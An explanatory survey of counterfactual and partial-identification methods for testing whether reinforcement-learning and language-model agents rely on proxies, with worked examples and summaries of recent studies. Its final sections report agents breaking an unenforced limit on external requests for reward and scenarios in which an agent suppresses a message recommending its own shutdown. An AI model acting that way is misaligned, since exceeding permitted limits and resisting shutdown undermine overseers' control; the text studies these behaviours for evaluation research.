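
Research on counterfactual advice has examined what we can conclude when we know only part of the causal structure. Wachter and colleagues explained a refused loan by treating the applicant's features as independent. The explanation describes the bank's model, but it may be poor advice because changing one feature can change others. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simulated example in which asking for a smaller loan also changes how long the loan runs.

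They prove that even unlimited data, including data from randomised experiments, may not determine what would have happened to one individual. Their proof uses two models with three variables. In both, X₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. X₂ is 0 if X₁ is 0, and otherwise it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The noise U₃ can be a random digit from 0 to 9. If X₁ and X₂ differ, X₃ copies X₂ when U₃ = 0 and X₁ otherwise. If they are equal, then

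X₃ = U₃ in model A, and X₃ = 9 − U₃ in model B.

Suppose we observe X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0 and X₃ = 0. Since X₃ copied X₂, U₃ must have been 0. If X₁ had been 0, X₂ would still have been 0, and X₃ would have been 0 in model A but 9 in model B. No experiment can distinguish the models, because U₃ and 9 − U₃ are both uniformly distributed over the whole numbers from 0 to 9. The models differ only in their predictions of what would have happened in a case we have already observed.

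Karimi and colleagues conclude that advice on which features to change can generally come with a guarantee only if we know the true equations, unless the changed features have no effects on other features. Testing a policy on a complete edited input falls under this exception because we set every feature ourselves. We can therefore be certain of the policy's response to that input without knowing how the rest of the game works. We lose this guarantee when we ask how the rest of a particular episode would have gone.

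For such cases, Karimi and colleagues propose two methods, both of which assume a known causal graph and no hidden common causes. One averages over many possible equations, assuming that each variable is some function of its causes plus bell-shaped noise. The other makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of a change on people who share the features that the change would not affect. Both methods can require a margin of safety,

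E[h] ≥ 0.5 + γ · SD[h],

where h is the bank's estimated probability of approving the loan, SD is its standard deviation and γ sets the degree of caution.

In a simulated loan application with seven variables and a linear classifier, a method that fitted a single set of linear equations gave advice that worked for only 19% of applicants. Averaging over equations raised this to 100%, and averaging over similar people raised it to 94%. Both averaging methods asked applicants to make larger changes, with an average size of 18.0 when averaging over equations and 23.7 when averaging over similar people, compared with 15.4 for the single set. The methods assume that the causal graph is known, which was true in these simulations, so the results don't show how well they would work with a wrong graph.

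Someone studying a policy in a simulator often has an advantage over the bank's customers. Déletang and colleagues' simulator records the random seed, so a researcher can return to an earlier moment, change one thing and continue with the same noise. The researcher can therefore find out what would have happened in a particular episode without estimating the equations.

If the investigator has only a recording, the answer depends on assumptions about the agent. In another of their experiments, an unknown agent chose a red reward behind one door, and the researchers asked what it would have chosen if the other door had been open. They had trained one agent to seek red rewards and another to seek green ones, and assumed that the unknown agent was one of these two types. Their model gave a 99.2% probability that it would have chosen red again. They point out that such a claim can't be verified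 and would have no basis without a suitable group of known agents for comparison.

Karimi and colleagues' second method suggests asking how often the agent turns left in similar levels when we move the coin, which is a more modest question than what would have happened in one recorded episode. If we can set the coin's position, we can estimate this frequency by running new episodes. When we can't run that experiment and know only part of the causal graph, we may get only a range of possible frequencies.

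### Learning a causal model alongside the policy

Recent work in causal reinforcement learning tries to give agents an explicit causal model. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes the environment's true structural causal model from the simpler diagram that the agent uses. For imitation learning, it develops a complete graphical condition for when copying an expert can achieve the expert's performance. Someone who correctly applies this condition to the wrong diagram may still reach the wrong conclusion.

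Da Costa Cunha and colleagues' 2025 survey also introduces four algorithms and eleven test environments. One algorithm, CausalPPO, modifies a standard training method to ignore misleading features and achieved what they call a gap reduction of 99.8% to 100%. Another, CAE-PPO, infers a hidden common cause from the agent's experience and closed 101% of the gap between a standard agent and an ideal reference agent. The researchers designed the environments to contain particular causal problems, so the results don't show whether the algorithms would find an unsuspected proxy in a game such as CoinRun.

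Their ExplainableSCM is more relevant to counterfactual explanations because it explains decisions with a structural causal model. They report that its explanations were 82% more stable and that it predicted the environment's behaviour almost perfectly. Neither figure measures whether the explanations are true of the policy. An explanation can be stable but wrong, and a model could predict exactly how the coin and the wall behave without showing which of them the agent follows.

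The problem of the three level programs also applies to a causal model learned from ordinary play. If the coin and the wall were together in every level, the separate, wall-first and coin-first models would all predict the recorded data perfectly, and more recordings of the same kind would not tell them apart. An agent that explores can break correlations that depend on its own behaviour, such as the one between braking and the brake light, but it can't break those that the level builder imposes.

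Such a model could still help an investigator decide what to test, as long as the investigator checks the model's predictions and the policy's responses separately. If a learned model predicts that the wall will follow the coin, we can move the coin in the game and see whether the wall moves too. If the wall stays where it was, the model is wrong, even if it predicted recorded play well. We need a separate test to find out whether the agent follows the coin or the wall.

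## What follows when a counterfactual is only partly identified?

Rerunning a game without its marker shows how often the agent still reaches the coin, but it may give only a range for the probability that one recorded success would have happened anyway. Researchers call this partial identification. A range can still be enough to show whether an agent relied on a proxy.

### Two questions about one marker

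Suppose an agent has to find a coin in a level with moving enemies, and a marker flag stands beside the coin, as it did in training. The enemies move at random, so the agent sometimes fails. We take 2,000 levels, remove the marker from 1,000 of them at random, and let the agent play them all. It reaches the coin in 600 of the levels with a marker and 500 of the levels without one. On average, removing this proxy lowers the agent's success rate by ten percentage points, from 60% to 50%.

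We can also ask whether, in a particular one of the 600 successful runs, the agent would still have reached the coin if the marker had been missing. Bareinboim and colleagues put this question and the previous one on different levels of what they call Pearl's Causal Hierarchy. In their example, a driver may ask whether braking hard will avoid an accident, or ask afterwards whether braking hard prevented one. Other drivers' experience can help answer the first question, while the second is about what happened to this driver on one occasion.

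The run depended partly on chance, because the enemies happened to move a certain way and will move differently in a rerun. Déletang and colleagues' simulator can replay a run from a recorded random seed, which isn't possible with a physical robot. But even in a simulator, this avoids the problem only if the change doesn't disturb the sequence of random numbers. If the agent takes a new route and the game draws one extra number as a result, every later enemy move may change.

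### The probability of necessity

The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the probability that a success which happened with a supposed cause present would have been a failure without it. Write Y₁ for the result a run would have with the marker and Y₀ for the result the same run would have without it, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because we assigned the marker at random,

PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | Y₁ = 1).

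We never observe both results for the same run, but every run must belong to one of four types. If a is the share of runs that succeed either way, the two success rates determine the other three shares:

| | Succeeds without marker | Fails without marker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with marker | a | 0.6 − a | 0.6 |
| Fails with marker | 0.5 − a | a − 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

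No share can be negative, so a lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The runs that succeed only with the marker therefore make up between 0.1 and 0.5 of all runs. Dividing by 0.6, we find that between 17% and 83% of the successes depended on the marker. For any success rates p with the marker and q without it, the same argument gives

max(0, (p − q)/p) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p).

The two ends describe very different agents. At the lower end, 100 runs in 1,000 succeed only with the marker, 500 succeed either way and 400 fail either way. At the upper end, 500 runs succeed only with the marker, 400 succeed only without it and 100 succeed either way. The upper end could occur if the agent takes one route when it sees the marker and another when it doesn't, and the enemies usually block exactly one of the two. Both agents succeed 60% of the time with the marker and 50% without it. Testing on a million more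 levels would give us more precise percentages, but we still couldn't tell which agent we have.

### Assumptions that give a single number

If the marker never makes a run fail, no run can succeed only without it. Then 0.5 − a = 0, so a = 0.5 and PN = 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. This assumption narrows the range we got from the experiment to its lower end.

The popular *Gumbel-max* causal model builds in the same choice less visibly. Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed it in 2019 for counterfactual questions about sequences of decisions. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) describes how it works. For each possible outcome, the model adds a random number, drawn from a lopsided bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of the outcome's probability. The outcome with the highest total occurs. This reproduces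 the original probabilities exactly. To answer a counterfactual question, we keep the random numbers that fit what happened and put in the probabilities for the altered situation.

With the marker, our agent succeeds if

log 0.6 + g(success) > log 0.4 + g(failure),

which means that g(failure) − g(success) is below log 1.5, or about 0.41. Without the marker, both probabilities are 0.5, so the difference has to be below 0. Any run that meets the second condition also meets the first, and so no run succeeds only without the marker. The model returns 17% because its form rules out the 400 runs in 1,000 that the marker might have spoiled. If the agent had succeeded more often without the marker, the model would instead have ruled out every run in which the marker helped.

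### Considering every model that fits

We can ask what all the models that fit the data have in common, instead of choosing one. The unobserved noise in these models could have any distribution, and the equations could have any form. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) proves that it is still enough to consider a finite family of *canonical causal models* if each observed variable has finitely many values.

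The four types of run in the table above show why. The enemies may move in countless ways, but only the results with and without the marker matter for our question. There are four possible pairs of results, so a noise variable with four values can represent all the enemies' effects on the result. In general, the noise has to specify a function for each variable, which gives the variable's value for every combination of values of its direct causes. When several variables share hidden causes, the number of noise values needed is the product of the number of possible functions for each variable. For a chain of three yes-or-no variables, Z → X → Y, with hidden causes linking them all, this is 2 × 4 × 4 = 32.

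Zhang and colleagues then treat the probabilities of the noise values as unknowns. Among all the choices that reproduce the data, they look for the ones that make the counterfactual probability as small and as large as possible. For the marker, we minimise and maximise

θ(only with) / 0.6

subject to

θ(either way) + θ(only with) = 0.6,
θ(either way) + θ(only without) = 0.5,

where the four θs are at least 0 and add up to 1. The answers are again 17% and 83%. These bounds are *tight*, meaning that some model that fits the data attains each end. Nobody can narrow them without more information or another assumption.

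The method works for any causal graph with finite variables, provided the graph is correct. It can also combine recorded data with experimental data. With several hidden variables, however, the calculation multiplies unknown probabilities and can take exponentially long. Zhang and colleagues therefore also approximate the bounds by drawing thousands of models that are plausible given the data and calculating the counterfactual in each.

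In one of their tests, a cause and its effect shared a hidden cause, and the researchers had 1,000 observations but no experiments. They wanted to estimate the share of cases in which the effect would occur with the cause but not without it. The true share was 0.19. The sampled range was 0 to 0.68, which matched the tightest possible bounds. In our example the same quantity lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and we could exclude zero only because we had assigned the marker at random. Another test combined observations and experiments on three variables with ten values each, and gave a range of 0.49 to 0.85 around a true value of 0.64. In a case where the data determined the answer, the samples clustered around it.

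### Bounds for a whole sequence of decisions

So far we have treated a run as one cause followed by one result. Lally and colleagues (2026) study *Markov decision processes*, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. They consider an agent that took action a in state s and reached state s′, and ask how likely it would have been to reach state t′ if it had instead taken action b in state t.

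A canonical model of such a process has to specify a next state for every combination of state and action. With S states and A actions, there are S to the power S × A ways to do so. For a grid of 16 squares and four moves, that is 16⁶⁴, or about 10⁷⁷. Lally and colleagues prove that nobody has to go through them, because the bounds depend only on what can follow from the observed state and action and from the altered ones. If p is the ordinary probability of the transition we observed, and q that of the transition we are asking about, then without further assumptions

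max(0, (q − (1 − p))/p) ≤ counterfactual probability ≤ min(1, q/p).

With p = 0.6 for succeeding with the marker and q = 0.5 for failing without it, the formula gives a range of 17% to 83%. The range can never be wider than (1 − p)/p, so it can be wide only if the observed outcome was far from certain. If that outcome had a probability of 95%, the range is at most about five percentage points wide. If its probability was 50% or less, this limit does not constrain the range.

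In a sequence, even small uncertainties add up. If each of ten steps would have gone the same way with a probability between 0.9 and 1, all ten would have done so with a probability between 0.35 and 1. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions that a user can switch off:

- *Counterfactual stability* means that the outcome can change from the observed one to another only if the change made the other outcome relatively more likely.
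- *Counterfactual monotonicity* means that an outcome we saw cannot be less likely in the altered run than it ordinarily would be there. An outcome that was possible but didn't happen cannot be more likely.

If the agent reached the coin with the marker, monotonicity implies that it would have had at least the ordinary 50% chance of reaching it without the marker. This narrows the range from 17–83% to 50–83%. Stability doesn't narrow it further, because Lally and colleagues apply it only to the transition that occurred. If we also applied it to the failed runs, none of them could have succeeded without the marker, and we would be back at 83%.

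Monotonicity was introduced to avoid results like the following. A process in state 0 can stay there or move to state 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and we see it move to 1. From state 1, it would ordinarily move to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. For the counterfactual in which it started in state 1, the Gumbel-max model raises the probability of moving to state 2 to 0.65, even though we saw that the process did not move there. Monotonicity keeps it at 0.6, which is more intuitive. But without assumptions the bounds on this probability run from 0 to 1, so both figures depend on the assumptions used to get them.

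The researchers tested the bounds in two grid worlds (GridWorld and Frozen Lake), a sepsis treatment simulation and an aircraft control task. They ran GridWorld in a fairly predictable version (p = 0.9) and a much noisier one (p = 0.4). The table gives averages over 20 recorded runs. The widths leave out transitions that the bounds rule out, and the times are for building the complete set of counterfactual probabilities.

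| Environment | Width with both assumptions | Width with neither | Time for the bounds | Time for Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, p = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.3 s | 56 s |
| GridWorld, p = 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.3 s | 55 s |
| Frozen Lake | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.4 s | 100 s |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 0.14 | 688 s | 2,940 s |
| Aircraft | 0.18 | 0.19 | 7 s | 74 s |

Noise widened the ranges far more than dropping the assumptions did. Ranges for the same grid were more than six times as wide when its outcomes were less predictable, while dropping both assumptions never widened them by more than a quarter. The bounds were also 4 to 251 times faster to calculate than the Gumbel-max probabilities, which have to be estimated by sampling.

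The paper checks whether counterfactual results, averaged over many recorded runs, match what we would get by actually running the alternative policy, as they should. In the noisy GridWorld, the average bounds contained the true value, but the Gumbel-max model also came close to it. We can't use agreement on the average to determine which model is right about a single run, just as we couldn't use the two success rates in the marker example.

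Lally and colleagues also used the bounds to choose better actions for a recorded run, by maximising the reward under the least favourable model. In that worst case, their choices beat those based on Gumbel-max in every environment. In Sepsis, for example, they received an average reward of 1,660, compared with −85. Their method was almost certain to win this comparison because it optimised for exactly that case, but the gap shows how much reward someone can lose by trusting a single model that is wrong.

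### When the probabilities are themselves estimates

All of this assumes that we know the transition probabilities, but usually we have only estimated them from a limited number of runs. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) extend the bounds to this case. They replace each probability with a confidence interval and look for the lowest and highest counterfactual probability that any process within those intervals allows.

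With about 1,000 runs in each condition, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate would be roughly 0.57 to 0.63 with the marker and 0.47 to 0.53 without it. Without further assumptions, the lower bound on the share of successes that depended on the marker becomes (0.47 − 0.43)/0.57, or 7%, and the upper bound 0.53/0.57, or 93%. Collecting more runs would narrow the range towards 17–83%, but no further. If the estimated intervals contain the true process with a probability of at least 90%, the counterfactual range contains the true counterfactual process with at least that probability.

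Their experiments show the same limit. In the predictable GridWorld, they estimated how much reward a better policy would have earned in runs recorded under a worse one. The true average was 333. With transition probabilities estimated from 10,000 simulated runs, the average range was 183 to 398, and with a million runs it was 241 to 389. With the exact probabilities it was still 249 to 387. More data therefore removed most of the statistical uncertainty, but a range of about 140 remains because the causal model is unknown.

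In one group of cases, the simple formula gives a lower bound that is valid but looser than necessary. Calculating the tight bound instead changed the bounds for at most 4.4% of transitions, and narrowed those by 0.06 or less on average. The looser bounds took about 10 seconds to compute for the aircraft task, compared with 293 seconds for a Gumbel-max version. For Sepsis, the Gumbel-max version was too slow to run.

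The method also searches for the fewest action changes that would have raised the expected reward to a chosen threshold under every admissible model. In one GridWorld run that ended in a fire, a single change would usually have kept the agent out of the fire but would never have got it to the goal. With two changes, more than 60% of the altered runs reached the goal. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were necessary. For a successful run, the search can be reversed to find which actions the success depended on.

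### From changed actions to a moved marker

Both papers vary the agent's actions, but to detect a proxy we keep the policy fixed and vary what the agent observes. Formally, the bounds allow this because they cover changes in state as well as action. If the state includes the marker, removing the marker puts the agent in a different state, and we run the policy to find its action there. This step needs no new assumption if the policy is deterministic, but a random choice of action is another chance event that needs its own bounds.

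The transition probabilities are harder to get. If the marker always stood beside the coin, recordings contain no transitions with the marker anywhere else, so we need a simulator or new runs.

The stability and monotonicity assumptions also don't narrow the bounds here. A marker that we remove stays removed, so every state in the altered run differs from every state the recorded run could have reached. Lally and colleagues prove in the first paper that the two assumptions exclude nothing when the two sets of possible next states don't overlap. To make the sets overlap, we could leave the marker out of the description and compare only the positions of the agent and the enemies. But we would then also have to assume that the marker affects nothing in the game except the agent's choices.

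For a flag that is only painted on the background, we can check that assumption in the game's code and then do better than an interval. As long as the policy would choose the same actions without the marker, the altered run is identical to the recorded one. So we erase the marker from each frame of a recorded success and run the policy on the edited frames. If a deterministic policy never chooses a different action, that success did not depend on the marker. If the actions stay the same throughout 300 of the 600 successes, at most the other 300 can have depended on the marker, and the upper bound falls from 83% to 50%. Monotonicity gave the same limit, but this one is based on the policy's own responses. For the remaining 300 runs, we need bounds only from the first changed action onwards.

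Moving the coin raises a different problem, because it changes what counts as a success. Suppose an unrecorded background detail sends the agent right in half of the levels and left in the other half, wherever the coin is. The agent will succeed half the time with the coin on either side, but every success with the coin on the right would have been a failure with the coin on the left. If we assumed monotonicity, we would wrongly conclude that this is true of at most 50% of those successes. Investigators are looking for agents that ignore the coin, so the assumption is unsafe when we move the goal.

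### From an interval to a verdict

When Lally and colleagues search for better actions, they accept a set of changes only if it meets the threshold under every admissible model. We can apply the same rule to reliance on a proxy. Before looking at the results, we choose a claim, such as "more than a quarter of the agent's successes depended on the marker". The claim is established if the whole range lies above 25%, excluded if none of it does, and undecided otherwise.

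| Success with marker | Success without marker | Successes that depended on it | More than a quarter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 50–61% | established |
| 95% | 90% | 5–11% | excluded |
| 60% | 50% | 17–83% | undecided |
| 40% | 40% | 0–100% | undecided |

In the last row, removing the marker doesn't change the success rate, but every success may still have depended on the marker, as in the example of the moved coin. Anyone who looked only at averages would miss this possibility. It matters when the mix of levels changes, because the runs the marker helped and the runs it spoiled may then no longer cancel out.

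The verdict also depends on the claim being tested. Success rates of 60% with the marker and 50% without it are enough to show that some successes depended on the marker, because at least one in six did. To rule out any dependence from success rates alone, we would have to find that the agent never fails without the marker. When the rates are estimates, we should apply the rule to the wider range of 7–93%. Even if we establish that the agent relies on the marker, we still don't know whether it pursues the marker or uses it to find the coin.

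Assumptions can change a verdict without any new evidence. For the 60% and 50% agent, assuming that the marker never hurts puts the share at 17% and rules out the claim. Assuming monotonicity gives a range of 17–50%, which leaves the claim undecided. Readers can't see this from the verdict alone, so a report should also state the range without assumptions.

### What narrows the range

Running more levels of the same kind removes only the sampling error, so we need different information. The most direct source is a recorded seed, which lets us replay each success without the marker and count the failures. If we can't do that, we can often learn a lot by sorting the runs we already have.

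Suppose we notice that the enemies start near the coin in half of the levels and far from it in the other half. The overall success rates are still 60% and 50%, but they hide two different patterns:

| Enemies' starting position | Success with marker | Success without marker | Runs that succeed only with marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from coin | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Near coin | 20% | 40% | 0–20% |

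In the levels with distant enemies, the agent always succeeds with the marker, so the 40% of runs that fail without it must have needed it. In the other levels, only 20% of runs succeed with the marker, so at most 20% can have needed it. Averaging over both kinds of level, between 20% and 30% of all runs succeed only with the marker, which is 33–50% of the successes. We now know, without running any more levels, that more than a quarter of the successes depended on the marker, which was undecided before.

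The table also contradicts the assumption that the marker never hurts, because the agent does better without the marker when enemies are near the coin. This assumption and the Gumbel-max model both gave 17%, which lies outside the new range. If we apply the Gumbel-max model to the two kinds of level separately, it gives 33%, so its estimate depends on whether we recorded where the enemies started.

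We can sort runs only by something fixed before the marker could have any effect. We can therefore use the enemies' starting positions, but not the agent's route, which the marker may have influenced. Sorting can refute the assumption that the marker never hurts but can't prove it, because runs it helped and runs it hurt may still cancel out within every group we compare.

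## Do these tests carry over to language-model agents?

We can test an agent built on a language model in the same basic way, but it is harder to say what counts as a small change or as the same action. The agent's prompt may contain instructions, a task and documents. It responds with text, which may include tool calls, such as a web search or code to run, and the results become input for the next step. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes an episode by the user's prompt X, the agent's actions A, the environment's feedback Z and the agent's final report Y.

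### Matched prompts instead of minimal edits

Text has no obvious equivalent of the distance between two game states. Changing "may" to "may not" adds one word and reverses a permission, while a complete paraphrase can leave the meaning intact. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* therefore starts from a set of admissible edits, meaning changes the user might want to make to the prompt. An investigator can also list edits in advance, but the list is unlikely to reveal a proxy that nobody suspected.

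Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may search the web in one run and not in the next, even with the same prompt. A single changed action is therefore very weak evidence that changing the prompt had an effect, and we have to compare how often the agent takes that action under each prompt.

Suppose we suspect that an agent searches the web whenever a question is labelled "Reference", whether or not it needs to look anything up. We could use this pair of prompts:

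- "A baker sells 12 rolls at 40p each. How much money does she take?"
- "Reference: A baker sells 12 rolls at 40p each. How much money does she take?"

This is a proxy-distinguishing situation, because the sum requires no search. If we run each prompt 200 times, and the agent searches in 42 runs with the label and 2 without it, the effect of the label is

42/200 − 2/200 = 21% − 1% = 20 percentage points,

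with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 26 points. More runs would narrow the interval, but only for this question about rolls. To show that the agent relies on the label in general, we need pairs made from many different questions. We should also try a neutral label such as "Note", in case any extra word at the start has the same effect.

Many edits have more side effects than this one. Deleting an email's threat to replace the agent also makes the email shorter and less dramatic. This is the text version of a fat-hand intervention, and adding a neutral sentence of the same length only partly corrects it.

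### Cues that trigger unnecessary searches

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, made this kind of comparison with agents in which they had deliberately created a misleading correlation. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, which usually benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems from DeepMath, which usually benefit from running Python code. The reward depended only on the final answer.

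In each training run, the researchers added one cue to all the questions of one kind. The three cues for factual questions suggested searching: a tag that looked like an entry in a web index, a "reference" tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The three for mathematics problems suggested programming; one was the first line of a Python script. No cue affected whether a question required a tool.

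The researchers then gave the agents new mathematics problems with and without the cue. Some came from DeepMath and others from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems not used in training. The table shows how often the agents searched the web.

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
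| Answer tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

For agents trained on the same questions without cues, adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points. The cues therefore had little effect until training linked them to searching. Someone who looked only at final answers could easily have missed the problem. With the web-index tag, the agent searched on 40% of the GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the tag.

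The programming cues did not produce a similar habit of running Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent's accuracy rose during training from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly improved on mathematics. When they swapped the cues, programming cues attached to factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, and search cues attached to mathematics had no clear effect. They conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well, and that it is stronger if the cue's meaning suits the tool. The first conclusion is tentative because it relies on comparing two kinds of question that differ in many other ways.

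The researchers also varied how often questions with the answer-tag cue were factual. When all of them were, the cue raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The effect was 12.1 points at 90% and 11.7 at 80%, but it disappeared at 70% and was no more than 2.1 at 60% and 50%. The shortcut therefore persisted even when one in five questions with the cue was not factual. This apparent threshold may differ in other settings, because the experiment used one cue and a single run of 30 training steps at each level.

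To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each call it judged unnecessary. The search rate on mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less for all three search cues, and accuracy on those problems did not fall overall. But the results with this reward cover only mathematics, where an agent that had stopped searching altogether would have done just as well, so they don't show whether the agent still searched when it needed to.

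By the definitions used here, this is causal confusion in the choice of actions, not evidence of a wrong goal. The cue changed how the agent went about answering a question, but the agent was still trying to answer it. To show that searching had become a goal, we would have to test whether the agent still searches when searching would prevent it from answering correctly.

### The same task with different permissions

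Matched prompts can also show whether an agent follows a rule or merely avoids the actions that the rule usually forbids. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to complete computing jobs either locally or through requests to an external service. The prompt limited the number of requests, but nothing enforced the limit, and exceeding it could earn a higher reward. Each task had a twin that differed only in allowing more requests.

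| 48 attempts for each figure | Before training | Trained on task reward | Also penalised for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules under the lower limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Lawfully went beyond the lower limit when permitted | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

The second row rules out the possibility, left open by the first, that the agent in the last column had simply learned to avoid external requests. In one pair, it made 9 requests under the lower limit and 17 under the higher one. The agent trained only on task reward broke the rules far more often, but this was not goal misgeneralisation, because the reward itself favoured breaking them.

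Shen also found that a mixture of training tasks can look safer early in training than it does later. When violations were profitable in only 25% of the training tasks, the agent committed profitable violations in 97.9% of its attempts on the restricted version of these jobs after 128 training updates, up from 18.8% at an earlier stage. Shen's setting differs from Yang and colleagues', but the result is another reason not to treat their 80% figure as a safe limit.

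### Comparing behaviour with internal maps

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour to separate false beliefs from a wrong goal. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The agent could see the whole grid, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything.

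The agent made the best possible move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. The experimenters then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. If the agent had learned to head for one corner, like the mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained, some of these changes should have hurt its performance.

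The results were less reassuring when the experimenters added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the experimenters removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The agent in the game of keys and chests also collected too many keys, but this agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs without a door.

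The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity, to find out what the model represented about the grid. Their best probe correctly identified up to 75.7% of the squares when given the activity from just before the model began to reason, and it placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the agent's actual moves.

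The two kinds of evidence mostly agreed. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, which suggests that the agent was often pursuing the intended goal with a mistaken picture of the grid. But even an unrelated map would make some errors look right by chance, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal on open ground. Repeating the comparison with maps decoded from other grids would show how many.

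It is also unclear whether the agent uses the information the probes found. The researchers replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the agent's choices only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once. Replacing it in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of decoding the map fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to decode. The map probes had no category for keys, so they can't explain why the agent went after useless keys.

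### When the same word means a different action

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and it chooses each one partly by chance. We could therefore ask what it would have written in a particular run if the prompt had been different but the chance events the same. Earlier methods answer this with the Gumbel-max model, which Lally and colleagues criticise. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) also criticise these methods for always making the observed tokens more likely, even if their meaning has changed.

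In one example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. We ask what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to confront the lion and options 1 and 3 are cautious. A counterfactual over tokens makes option 2 more likely because the agent chose "2" before, so it predicts that a cautious agent would be more inclined to confront the lion.

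Pona and colleagues instead introduce a variable Y for the meaning of the action, in this case whether it is cautious or brave. Their method has three steps:

1. Infer which values of the unobserved noise in Y fit the cautious choice in the first scene.
2. Use them to calculate how likely a cautious choice would be in the second scene.
3. Divide that probability among the cautious options in proportion to how often the model would normally choose them, and do the same for the brave ones.

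Suppose the model would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the lion scene with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the second step raises the probability of caution from 0.5 to 0.8, the new probabilities are 0.32, 0.2 and 0.48.

In one test, the researchers altered a model that was writing short biographies of men so that it would write about women. The most likely profession changed in 40% of the token-level counterfactuals but only 4% of the abstract ones. In another test, they changed the last token of a prompt taken from a Reddit comment. With GPT-2 XL, the most likely emotion in the continuation changed in 32% of the token-level counterfactuals and 2% of the abstract ones. These results partly follow from the design, because the method uses the observed profession or emotion to choose the new text. The models were small and old. Someone also has to choose the categories or have another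 language model find them.

The method is less suited to detecting a proxy, because it assumes that a tendency such as caution carries over from one scene to the next. An agent that always picks the second option would also have hidden from the bear, and for that agent the token-level prediction would be right. To find out whether an agent is cautious or just picks the second option, we can run it repeatedly in the lion scene with the options in different orders. Classifying actions by meaning is still useful when we tally the results, since "hide behind a tree" and "crouch in the bushes" should count as the same choice.

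### Varying a scenario to separate motives

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, used many edited scenarios to study why language models do things their users would not approve of. For example, an agent that sorts messages for a company's chief executive might suppress one that recommends shutting the agent down. The agent might be protecting itself, or the scenario might be so contrived that it could push a model into almost any behaviour. Seeing an agent sometimes suppress the message doesn't show which explanation is right, but varying the threat while keeping the rest of the scenario fixed can help.

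The researchers independently varied 12 features of 11 scenarios and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Six of the features were strategic, such as a threat to the agent or a conflict between its goals and people's. The others included instructions to act independently and the date on which the scenario took place. Their statistical model estimates

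odds of disapproved behaviour = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)),

where b depends on the model and the scenario, and each c is the effect of one feature F. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts about the same as one from 33% to 50%, because both double the odds. The formula adds up separate effects, so it could miss a policy like the two-cue agent's.

Strategic and non-strategic features explained the behaviour about equally well. The most informative feature for inferring motives was whether the disapproved action could achieve anything. Under Ward and colleagues' account of intention, an agent that takes an action only to bring about an outcome should not take it if it can't affect that outcome. This feature had little influence, which is some evidence that concern for the outcome did not drive the behaviour. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the models may not have detected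 the difference, because the scenarios often described threats and conflicts over several paragraphs and conveyed this feature more subtly.

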